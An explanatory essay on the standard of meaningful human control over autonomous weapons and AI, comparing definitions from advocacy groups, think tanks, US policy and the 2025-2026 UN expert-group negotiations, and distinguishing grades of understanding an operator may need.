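# Meaningful human control and how much understanding it requires

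## What is meaningful human control, and what could it mean to understand a system?

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must control an autonomous system well enough to direct it and to be responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human action. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced it in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). Philosophers have since built a theory of the standard on two conditions, tracking and tracing. Writers on AI ethics now apply the standard to AI in general, from self-driving cars to medical diagnosis.

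In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016) derive the standard from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that it is time, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

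The person at the button has the power to decide whether the weapon fires but lacks knowledge, so the standard already requires some understanding. Its wording doesn't specify how much, or of what. One officer may know that a school stands next to the target but know nothing about the weapon's software, while another may have helped write the software but not know what is in front of the weapon tonight. The standard doesn't settle whether either officer presses the button with clarity.

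Roff and Moyes left this gap on purpose. They use the word "meaningful" mainly to mark the idea as one that policymakers still have to define together, and they treat where to draw the line as a political choice. Their list of what strengthens control, which runs from predictable technology to accountability, is a starting point for that work. The work is unfinished, since in discussions summarised by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, "meaningful human control" and "predictability" were both still listed among terms that mean different things in different professional communities.

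Accounts of meaningful human control differ a good deal in how much understanding they require. Liu and Xu hold that humans must understand how an AI system makes its decisions and have working means to correct it when it creates large risks or drifts from its goals. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, require less understanding. They argue that users of a weapon must be able to predict the effects of an attack and explain them afterwards, but do not need to fully understand how the weapon works.

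### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate classifies systems by the human's role. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) uses the usual labels. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

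The boundaries between these labels are not firm. Human Rights Watch counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it considers the supervision too limited to matter. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) uses a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person deliberates about specific targets before starting an attack. At the second, the person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, the program selects a target and the person only approves it. At the fourth, the person has a limited time to veto the attack, and at the lowest, the person has no part in it. Bode and Watts classify approving a program's target as on the loop, but under Human Rights Watch's definition a weapon that waits for a human command has a human in the loop. They also point out that approval and veto tend to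 merge in practice. When an air defence system runs at machine speed, an operator who must formally approve an attack effectively has a few moments to object.

The labels have a bigger defect for the present question, because they describe a person's position but not what that person knows. An operator in the loop who approves every shot may be the button-presser Roff and Moyes had in mind, while a supervisor on the loop may know the weapon thoroughly.

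### Four things that "understanding the system" can mean

An interceptor is a good test case because it is old, fairly simple and very fast. The US military's Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, or C-RAM, is a land-based version of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States first deployed C-RAM at bases in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds.

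Bode and Watts describe how air defence systems of this general kind work. A radar detects an object, and the system calculates its speed and trajectory. It compares these with approved engagement zones, which are based on data about the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also check electronically whether the object is friend or foe. The operators consult their rules of engagement. If there are several threats, a command module ranks them by preset criteria. The weapon then fires. In manual mode, an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, the system can fire within its preset limits while the operator supervises and may abort.

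Suppose an officer commands such a gun at a base. For this officer, understanding the gun could mean at least four things. These are working distinctions, since the literature has no settled vocabulary for them.

**Foreseeability** is the ability to anticipate a system's behaviour and effects, within stated limits, in the conditions where it will be used. The officer would know that if a mortar round comes towards the base tonight, the gun will probably fire within seconds, and roughly which part of the sky it will fire into. They would also know that debris will come down somewhere. Human Rights Watch notes that even a successful interception can produce shrapnel that injures civilians. The officer might learn all of this from good test results without knowing why the gun fires when it does.

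Foreseeability depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. Kayser and Pletsch give three reasons why guns like the Phalanx and Goalkeeper have raised fewer concerns than newer weapons. The guns stay in one position, so the user knows approximately where force will occur. The user is on the spot, notices when circumstances change, and can adjust the weapon or switch it off. The targets, munitions in the sky, are simple. Only the last reason concerns what the machine recognises. If the same gun, with the same software, were mounted on a vehicle and driven through a city, the officer could foresee much less. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a digest of studies by the UN's disarmament research institute, makes the general point that a system's predictability and understandability vary with the environment and with the person's capacity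 to understand.

**Functional understanding** is knowing what a system can and cannot do, when it fails and what effects it has, without knowing how it computes its outputs. In Kayser and Pletsch's example, a driver can ignore the details of the combustion engine but has to know what each pedal does. Likewise, the user of a weapon has to know what will trigger it and how limits on time and area will change its behaviour. Our officer might know that the gun reacts to fast objects on certain courses, that a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could look like a threat, and that a large enough salvo will get through. This lets the officer predict not only what will happen tonight, which foreseeability alone would allow, but also what would happen if the enemy changed weapons or the air force changed its routes.

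Bode and Watts use the same term in a slightly stronger sense. Their operator must understand how the targeting system "makes targeting decisions", including its known weaknesses, such as errors in classifying what the radar has detected. They also require the operator to understand the situation and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice of target.

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) raises a serious objection to stopping at functional understanding. It grants that this kind of understanding has advantages: it is less demanding than knowledge of mechanisms, it helps a user infer that similar inputs will produce similar decisions, and it includes an idea of what the system ought to do, which the officer needs in order to recognize a misfire. But the paper argues that aiming for no more means giving up, to some extent, on explaining why the system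 does what it does, and trusting a black box as one trusts an oracle. How worrying this is probably depends on the system. If engineers have tested a gun against the few kinds of object it will ever encounter, its users can rely on a long and relevant record. They have no such record for a system that regularly receives inputs unlike those in its tests.

**Understanding of reasons** is knowing which considerations led the system to a particular output. If the gun fired at ten past two in the morning, the officer would know that it did so because the object had the speed and course of a mortar round, was inside the engagement zone and returned no friendly signal. They would also know that the gun would not have fired if the object had returned a friendly signal. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use "explainability" for methods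 that show how a different input would have produced a different decision. They also warn that an explanation can be fluent and false. One technique for explaining image classifications in plain language produced after-the-fact rationalisations that did not always match the procedure the classifier had used. An officer who accepted such an explanation would mistakenly believe they understood why the gun fired.

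**Mechanistic understanding** is knowing how the system's internal workings produce its outputs. For the interceptor, this would mean knowing how signal processing turns radar echoes into a track, how the software extrapolates the track, and which thresholds it uses to class something as a threat. If programmers wrote those rules by hand, an engineer can read them. If a neural network does the classifying, there are no such rules to read, and researchers have to work out what its learned parameters compute. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this mechanistic interpretability and distinguishes it from behavioural interpretability, which studies only inputs and outputs. The paper describes interpretability in this narrower sense as explanation for theorists, which most base commanders are not, and reserves "explainability" for explanation that ordinary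 users and affected people can follow.

Mechanistic understanding does not seem to guarantee the other three grades. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) argues that revealing a system's inner workings does not necessarily make it comprehensible, because people need background knowledge to follow the description and because deep learning systems often rely on features too subtle or abstract for a human to recognise. An engineer could trace every calculation in the interceptor's tracking software and still foresee less than a sergeant who knows which helicopters are due back tonight. "Grade" is therefore only a rough term for how far into the machine a person's knowledge reaches, and a deeper grade need not bring better control.

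### Understanding and the ability to intervene

None of the four grades includes the ability to intervene, meaning the means, time and authority to stop, correct or override a system. The officer may understand the gun perfectly and still be too slow to stop it. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes on C-RAM, says operators have half a second to override it, and adds that few will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. An officer may also have a working off switch and plenty of time, but no idea when to use it.

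Critch and Krueger, who write about the risk of human extinction from AI, draw a similar distinction in different terms. They name three capabilities that humans need to delegate successfully to an AI system. Comprehension is the ability to understand "how an AI system works and what it will do". Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to retain or regain control of a situation, especially when comprehension or instruction has failed, for instance by shutting down, repairing or dismantling the system. Their example is a chief executive, Alice, and her employee Bob. Alice needs a basic grasp of how Bob works and what he can do. She has to explain her wishes so that he understands them. She also needs to be able to revoke his access to the building or dismiss him if he starts to behave erratically.

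Critch and Krueger's "control" is close to the ability to intervene, and is much narrower than the control in "meaningful human control", which also includes direction and responsibility. Instruction is not one of the four grades because it is something a person does. On the interceptor, it means setting the engagement zone and the kinds of target. This requires functional understanding, since an officer who does not know what a setting changes cannot use it to give instructions. The largest difference is in comprehension. Critch and Krueger's definition covers both how a system works and what it will do, and people dispute whether the standard needs both.

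Having one of the two halves without the other is easier with machines than with people. People can predict each other fairly well by imagining themselves in the other's place. Critch and Krueger caution that this does not carry over to AI, and cite an experiment on an image classifier that was right 86% of the time. Changing one pixel per image was enough to make it misclassify about 68% of the images. Nobody would have guessed this by analogy with human eyesight, so an overseer of such a system needs another way to foresee what it will do, whether by testing it, tightly limiting its use or examining its internals.

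It is also unclear whose understanding counts. Spazian and colleagues describe human control over force as the work of a chain of people, including political leaders, developers, commanders, operators and advisers, who make many of their decisions long before an attack. The interceptor's designers might have mechanistic understanding and its commander functional understanding, with nobody having both. The grade of understanding needed may also vary from system to system. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) doubt that one protocol can suit every autonomous weapon, and think that milder forms of human control might be enough for some defensive systems against rockets and missiles. If so, the understanding that is enough for the officer at the base may be far too little for someone who sends a weapon to search for targets in a town, or who oversees an AI system with no fixed list of tasks.

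## What did the people who coined the standard want commanders to understand?

The phrase grew out of a dispute about British policy. In March 2013 a government minister, Lord Astor, promised the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It described letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, rather than report targets to a supervisor, as "only a small technical step" that could be lawful. Article 36's *Killer Robots*, published in April 2013, responded to this discrepancy. The organisation pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a bare promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and to explain what that involved.

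Article 36 named three requirements. Operators and planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and "why any specific object has been suggested as a target". A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36 also discussed weapons that already fired without human approval of each target, such as shipboard anti-missile guns. The usual defence of these weapons was that the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where or for how long it is active. Article 36 did not reject this defence, but complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits so that, combined with the operator's understanding, they would guarantee control.

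Others soon adopted the phrase but dropped the words "over individual attacks". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, therefore asked what people are supposed to control: the weapon, its critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, or each attack. The answer affects who needs to know what. If good design and reliable functioning are enough, as some people argue, most of the necessary knowledge could be held by engineers who never hear about a particular battle, whereas control over an attack requires someone who knows about the specific target on the day of the attack.

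UNIDIR wrote that control rests above all on the operator's and the commander's thorough understanding of what a weapon does and what effects it has, combined with information about the situation on the ground. It also distinguished predicting a weapon's actions from predicting their results. A weapon can do exactly what its programmer expects and still have results the commander didn't expect, because the programmer didn't know what would be in the street.

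In a background paper for UN talks in April 2016, Article 36 gave a legal reason for requiring human control over each attack. The law of war applies to people, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the objective and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If a weapon moves from target to target for several days and the army counts the whole period as one attack, the commander makes this assessment only once, using information that goes out of date while the weapon is still operating. Article 36 argued that in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less predictability and so less control. The environments must be comparable because a commander may know more about a large stretch of sea than about a few streets.

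### Knowledge and power in the early definitions

Between 2014 and 2016, several other groups said what they thought control required. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who favour restrictions, gave three minimum conditions at the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) based their definition on how armed forces use weapons today. They wrote their paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Roff and Moyes's briefing paper and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* followed in 2016. Human Rights Watch gave no formal list, so its entry below comes from its account of how control would make a commander liable.

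| | What people must know | What people must be able to do | Other elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | The target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects, and why someone or something suggested this target | Start the attack by a positive action | Accountability |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Everything relevant about the target area; the target's significance; likely accidental effects | Deliberate, react to changes, and quickly suspend or abort the attack | None |
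| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the attack is lawful | Decide consciously; keep effective control of the weapon | Design, testing and training |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | The outcome sought, the technology and the context of use | Act while the information is current; intervene in time | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accountability |
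| Human Rights Watch, 2016 | The decision-making process | Choose when weapons fire and prevent unlawful attacks | Legal liability |

All five combine knowledge with power, and none treats an off switch as sufficient. Much of the knowledge concerns the world around the weapon. ICRAC's conditions are about the target area, the target and the people nearby, and include nothing about the machine's workings. None of the four grades of understanding covers knowledge of the weapon's surroundings by itself, though foreseeability depends on it.

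One could also try to secure control in ways that require less knowledge. Crootof (2016) reports in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that the International Committee of the Red Cross asked in 2016 for strict limits on a weapon's task, targets, surroundings, area and time of operation, and for humans to be able to oversee it and switch it off. Such limits reduce what a commander has to foresee, but whoever sets them still has to know which ones would make the particular weapon safe enough.

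### What "transparent" meant

Two April 2016 papers that Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote or co-wrote for the same UN meeting define "transparent" differently. In his paper with Heather Roff, a technology is transparent if a person can, when necessary, interrogate it about the "decisions, goals, subgoals or reasoning" behind its actions. Operators must also be able to understand the goals and constraints its designers gave it. In Article 36's background paper, a technology is transparent if "practical users can understand how it works".

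The examples that follow the second definition describe only functional understanding, although the definition alone could be read as requiring mechanistic understanding. A commander needs to know the weapon's target profiles, meaning the types of object it will treat as targets, whether or not the commander wants to hit them. The commander also needs to know how it applies force, since a heavy explosive with a wide blast endangers many more bystanders than a narrowly focused charge. A commander could learn all this from a good manual and a few days on a test range.

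Roff and Moyes went further, because answers about a system's reasoning would let users understand the reasons for what it does. They required that the system be designed so that it could answer "if necessary", but they did not say that a commander must have asked before each attack. They wanted interfaces for "the practical user and not for an ideal user in a lab", which also suggests that they weren't asking commanders to study software. They wanted the answers partly so that users could check that a system still served the right goal after the users' own intentions had changed, which test results from before the change would not show.

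Article 36's 2013 requirement also concerns reasons, but only for the choice of target. If an intelligence officer suggested the target, the commander can easily meet the requirement by asking the officer why. If software suggested it, the software has to provide the explanation, and Article 36 did not say how detailed that explanation must be. "It has the heat signature of an armoured vehicle" might be enough.

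Human Rights Watch's phrase, "knowledge of the decision-making process", is probably not the most demanding of all, although it looks that way out of context. The organisation wanted a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and expected a human to choose when weapons fire on targets, so the process a commander had to know about would be mostly a human one. None of these early papers required a commander to know how a system's internal workings produce its outputs.

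### The objection from history

Horowitz and Scharre objected that some of these requirements describe control that soldiers have hardly ever had. ICRAC asked for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", but armies have attacked places they could not see since at least the invention of the catapult. ICRAC also asked for a means of stopping an attack quickly, but a soldier who throws a rock can't call it back. A modern fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range relies entirely on data from sensors and computers to make the decision, and a computer then guides the missile. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles without a human command for each shot. Horowitz and Scharre argued that governments won't adopt a definition that excludes uncontroversial weapons, and that such a definition also fails to identify what is new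 about autonomy.

For the people who coined the standard, informed judgment separates a fighter pilot from someone who merely presses a button on cue. The pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation, and decides whether firing is lawful. Even a missile that nobody can call back after launch may be under effective control, because trained operators clearly understand how it will function in certain environments and what its limits are. They also did not require any one person to have the full picture. A pilot may bomb a fixed target that lawyers and staff officers chose, as long as each person is accountable for their own part.

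Crootof, a legal scholar, used the objection to warn that civilians could be worse off if the law demanded ICRAC's degree of awareness and control for every attack. Suppose a commander can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. Such a law could rule out the munition, which will often be the better choice for both sides because it keeps the attacker's troops at a distance and its accuracy reduces the need for excessive force.

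Part of the reply is that past practice cannot show that ignorance about who will be hit is always acceptable, because it includes prohibitions as well as the use of weapons like catapults. Human Rights Watch traces a concern with control back to the Hague Convention of 1907, which forbade unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control while watching the area. When the UN General Assembly condemned chemical and biological weapons in 1969, one of its reasons was that their effects are often uncontrollable and unpredictable.

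A soldier can understand completely how a pressure mine works and why it will go off, but cannot know who will step on it or in which year. A catapult crew may not know precisely whom the stone will hit either, but they know roughly where and when it will land. States banned the mine even though it is simple. Much of the difference between the two weapons is whether the user can foresee the effects within limits of place and time, which are the limits Article 36 cared about. Very little of it is how well the user understands the mechanism.

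Article 36 had conceded much of the objection. In its 2013 paper it asked for "adequate" information, a word that Horowitz and Scharre preferred to ICRAC's "full", and in its 2016 paper it accepted that commanders already use weapons without being certain of the effects. Roff and Moyes left open how far current practice should set the norm, noting that control over existing weapons has limits too. So the objection is strong only against ICRAC's conditions. In practice, though, a missile in flight for two minutes and a weapon that searches a district for two days might both pass a test of "adequate" or "sufficient" information, depending on who applies it.

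### The American wording

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control" and refers to judgment instead. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's current policy on autonomy in weapons, keeps the original 2012 directive's requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy also requires thorough checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, training and doctrine, which together are meant to give sufficient confidence in the weapon.

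Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, as CNAS noted when it published his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). The definition he later wrote with Horowitz similarly emphasizes design, testing and trained operators. In a statement to the UN talks, CNAS (2015) took no position on whether meaningful human control was a useful or necessary concept.

A requirement for "judgment" may be weaker than one for "control". UNIDIR called "judgment" the more passive word. Human Rights Watch thought the two phrases seemed intended to express the same idea, but that "control" was more likely to guarantee that a person could reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. Israel, which also prefers "judgment", said that people already exercise it when they design, test and deploy a weapon, and that a further requirement is unnecessary. On that reading, the officer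 who launches the weapon might add very little judgment.

The two terms seem to differ less in the understanding they require. A commander who has to judge whether force is appropriate needs to know at least what the weapon is likely to do. Horowitz and Scharre list, among the 2012 directive's requirements, an interface that makes the weapon's operation transparent to trained operators and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements support functional understanding and the ability to intervene, much as Article 36's papers do.

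The word "appropriate" is the weak point. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for missing an opportunity to clarify the old one's ambiguities. More than three years later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the requirement still lacked a clear definition. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to supply one in the draft defence bill it finished in June 2026. Under the draft, human operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data. The weapon must function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and the military must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

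The last item comes close to an understanding of reasons, but a record mainly helps later investigators. An operator may have no time to read it before the weapon fires. Congress had not settled the bill by late October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to include strong safeguards in it.

### What control is for

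In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini try to specify what the standard requires, starting from the ethical and legal concerns behind it. They give human control three functions, which call for different kinds of understanding. A person acts as a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from ending in an unlawful attack. Control also secures accountability, so that somebody answers for violations, and it preserves moral agency, so that people, not machines, decide about other people's lives.

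An operator who serves as a fail-safe has to notice when something is wrong. Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots in 2003, early in the Iraq War. To prevent such a mistake, an operator has to doubt the system's classification while there is still time to act. Functional understanding seems to matter most here, meaning knowledge of which friendly aircraft the system tends to mistake for threats and what its display looks like when it does. A full account of the classifier's code would not help in those seconds. The operator also needs current information from outside the system to check its conclusions against.

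Foreseeability matters more for accountability, because it is hard to fairly blame a commander for harm that no reasonable person in that position could have anticipated. Roff and Moyes mention a proposal of Roff's that would require little beyond this. It would treat advanced autonomous weapons like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and detect divers. The handler would be answerable for failing to train and care for the animal properly, but would not be expected to follow its reasoning.

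Human Rights Watch hoped that meaningful human control would close the accountability gap, but Crootof thinks it can't under current international criminal law. In her counterexample, an operator with good information and proper training deploys a well-tested, largely predictable weapon, which unexpectedly commits a serious violation. Investigators could identify the person in charge, but a court could not convict them, because the law requires wilful wrongdoing and there was none. More understanding before the attack would not necessarily change this, because the operator had already made an informed decision. Crootof proposes a new regime of "war torts" that would make states liable and compensate victims.

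Moral agency is the strongest argument for requiring commanders to understand a machine's reasons. A person who decides that someone may be killed needs grounds for that decision. If a commander has independent evidence that a building is an enemy headquarters, the machine's reasons for proposing it hardly matter. But if the proposal is the only evidence, a commander who approves it without knowing its grounds has left the decision to the machine. The fighter pilot is the difficult case, because the pilot's grounds do come from instruments. The decision to fire is arguably still the pilot's own, since the pilot has good evidence that radar is reliable and knows what a radar return means. That argument is less convincing for software that recommends targets based on hundreds of weak signals.

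### Agreement on a phrase

By the time these definitions were published, the phrase was already popular. Human Rights Watch counted at least nine states that referred to human control at the 2014 UN expert meeting and at least 27 at the meeting a year later. Horowitz and Scharre suspected that this agreement was partly empty. Without a clear definition, they wrote, the phrase could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to resolve the issue but only moves the argument to the word "meaningful". Several governments also called the concept too vague and subjective.

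Article 36 replied that the critics had missed the point, because "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have been just as vague until states worked out what kind of control they had in mind. This is a fair reply about the choice of adjective, but it doesn't address the suspicion that states liked the phrase because they hadn't yet worked that out.

Crootof accepts the suspicion and partly defends the vagueness. States often agree on a broad principle first and argue about its content later, as they did with the right to life. The law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering, and both rules are also vague. They settle extreme cases but leave others open to dispute. For instance, campaigners thought the rule against indiscriminate weapons already covered antipersonnel mines, while the United States maintained that self-deactivating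 "smart" mines were not inherently unlawful. Her one condition is that no reading of "meaningful human control" may weaken the existing duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions.

That condition protects civilians, but it barely specifies what the commander must know. Crootof imagines three states that all endorse "meaningful human control." One requires informed human approval of every action a weapon might take. Another requires only that an operator can watch the weapon and veto its actions. The third considers the original programming sufficient control, so its commanders could send out a weapon knowing hardly anything about how it chooses what to attack.

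## What have states agreed that users of autonomous weapons must understand?

Governments have tried to turn "meaningful human control" into agreed rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 2013 its member states decided to discuss autonomous weapons, beginning with informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The Group decides by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 members can block proposed wording.

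In 2023 the members asked the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Group had to work out what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on.

### The draft of December 2025

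The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* collected wording on which the Group had reached provisional consensus. Its strictest rule about knowledge bars states from using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances.

This foreseeability requirement means that a commander must both anticipate an attack's effects and limit them. A commander who releases a swarm of drones over a town, knowing that it will attack every vehicle there, can anticipate the effects but has not limited them. If the commander confines one drone to a single square kilometre but has no idea what it will attack, the effects are limited but not anticipated. The draft ruled out both attacks, but it did not require the commander to know how either weapon recognises a vehicle.

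The draft also stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful, and it recommended measures to achieve this. A human should assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Those responsible for using the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. To make this possible, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. They should also confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Like the limits the Red Cross had asked for in 2016, these reduce what the commander has to foresee. For example, a weapon might be able to attack only three times, within an hour, in one valley.

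Under another measure, the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. The draft specifically mentioned changes through real-time machine learning. If a weapon keeps learning after launch, test results may no longer describe it accurately, and the commander may be relying on outdated knowledge. The word "significantly" allows for minor changes, such as a drone changing course to avoid a hill.

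The December draft didn't always require that people be able to stop the weapon. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. A missile that nobody can call back would comply if it shut itself down after an hour, much as the 1907 Hague rule allowed drifting mines that soon became harmless. ICRAC had wanted a human to be able to abort every attack quickly.

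The draft's measures on preparation covered functional understanding. Under these measures, states should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. They should do this through testing, including realistic simulations, and by giving guidance, training and instructions to operators and those in the chain of command. A later paragraph recommended "understandable human-machine interfaces" and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. Under the draft, states should also counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

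Requiring an understandable interface demands less than requiring an understandable weapon. An operator might see on a clear display that the system has classified an object as a hostile drone with 90% confidence, without knowing why the system classified it that way. Article 36 had asked in 2013 that operators know why a person or system had suggested a target, but the December draft had no equivalent requirement. The draft also did not contain the word "meaningful" or any of the four words that the Group debated the following summer.

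The draft prohibited attacks with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, but it used "should" for nearly all of what it asked of states on testing, training, interfaces and deactivation. It therefore required foreseeable effects and only recommended functional understanding as a way of achieving them.

### Four disputed words

By July 2026 the draft report for the Group's last session included a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In August the chair proposed a stricter version, which removed the word "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" and made clear that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, had to be predictable. Delegates debated the paragraph on 2 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, gives the substance of their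 arguments.

Pakistan's delegate made the fullest case for keeping all four words. Under another paragraph of the draft, people were expected to judge whether an attack would be lawful from its anticipated effects. They can do this only if they can anticipate how the system will behave (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). The draft also required individual accountability and effective investigations. After the weapon has fired, investigators cannot work out what happened unless its makers built in traceability and explainability.

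Brazil divided the words in the same way. On this argument, predictability and reliability help the commander before an attack, while traceability and explainability help the investigator afterwards. So even these supporters were not mainly asking commanders to follow a machine's reasoning before they fired. Italy came closer to asking for that. Its delegate argued that the people who develop and use a system can find and correct its biases more easily if they understand how it reaches an outcome. That is a reason to want explanations before an attack, because finding a bias afterwards is too late to protect the people it harmed.

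Russia objected that nobody had defined the terms or shown how states would apply them. Its delegate offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. Ireland answered that people in many disciplines know these concepts well. Norway replied that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept, and that the Group was only collecting starting points for later work.

The supporters' own statements give the Russian objection some weight. Pakistan linked traceability to holding individuals accountable. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, the British delegate said that in technical usage the word generally means being able to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and has nothing to do with finding the person responsible. The United Kingdom therefore preferred to drop "traceable" and rely on "explainable".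 Both states want investigators to have good records, but they understand the word so differently that a weapons designer would struggle to know what to build.

The American delegate raised a more basic problem, arguing that the law of war contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon and that any such requirement had to be tied to the existing rules on attack. The delegation proposed that states ensure, through testing, that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects and can use it in compliance with those rules. As a duty, this is weaker than the four words, but unlike them it sets how much understanding is enough, which is whatever the commander needs to know to attack lawfully. A commander may need to know very little to fire a torpedo in an empty sea, but more than anyone can know to use a drone above a market.

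Israel wanted to delete "anticipated" from the ban itself. Its delegate argued that the law requires commanders to make a reasonable effort to estimate civilian harm from the information they have, but does not require that a weapon's effects can be anticipated. The delegate added that unexpected things often happen in battle. Austria replied that the paragraph had been in the draft for a long time and fully reflected existing law. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) argued in a joint statement that the duties to take precautions and to weigh expected harm presuppose that people can foresee what an attack will do. Israel is right that an unexpected outcome does not in itself make an attack unlawful, but it is hard to see how a commander could make a reasonable estimate for a weapon whose behaviour gives no basis for one.

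Several states accepted the words but wanted to qualify them. Türkiye's delegate said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, or for any complex system, including those people operate. France thought total explainability was not always possible or necessary in weapons that use machine learning. Both asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", and Australia, Singapore and Japan agreed. Norway thought the qualifier unnecessary, since nobody reading the text in good faith would take "predictable" to mean certain, but was willing to consider it.

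China wanted to delete three of the words for a different reason. Its delegate said rules should respect states' differing national and military circumstances and not intrude too far into their domestic affairs. This is an objection to outside rules on how states build and use weapons, regardless of what those rules require people to understand.

The positions of eight states that day show where the resistance lay.

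| | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| France | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep, with "adequately" |
| United Kingdom | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Keep | Preferably drop | Keep |
| India | Open to it, if reworded | Open to it, if reworded | Reservations | Reservations |
| Israel | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Delete | Delete |
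| Russia | Define first | No objection | Define first | Define first |
| China | Delete | No objection | Delete | Delete |
| United States | Leave out | Assess by testing | Leave out | Leave out |

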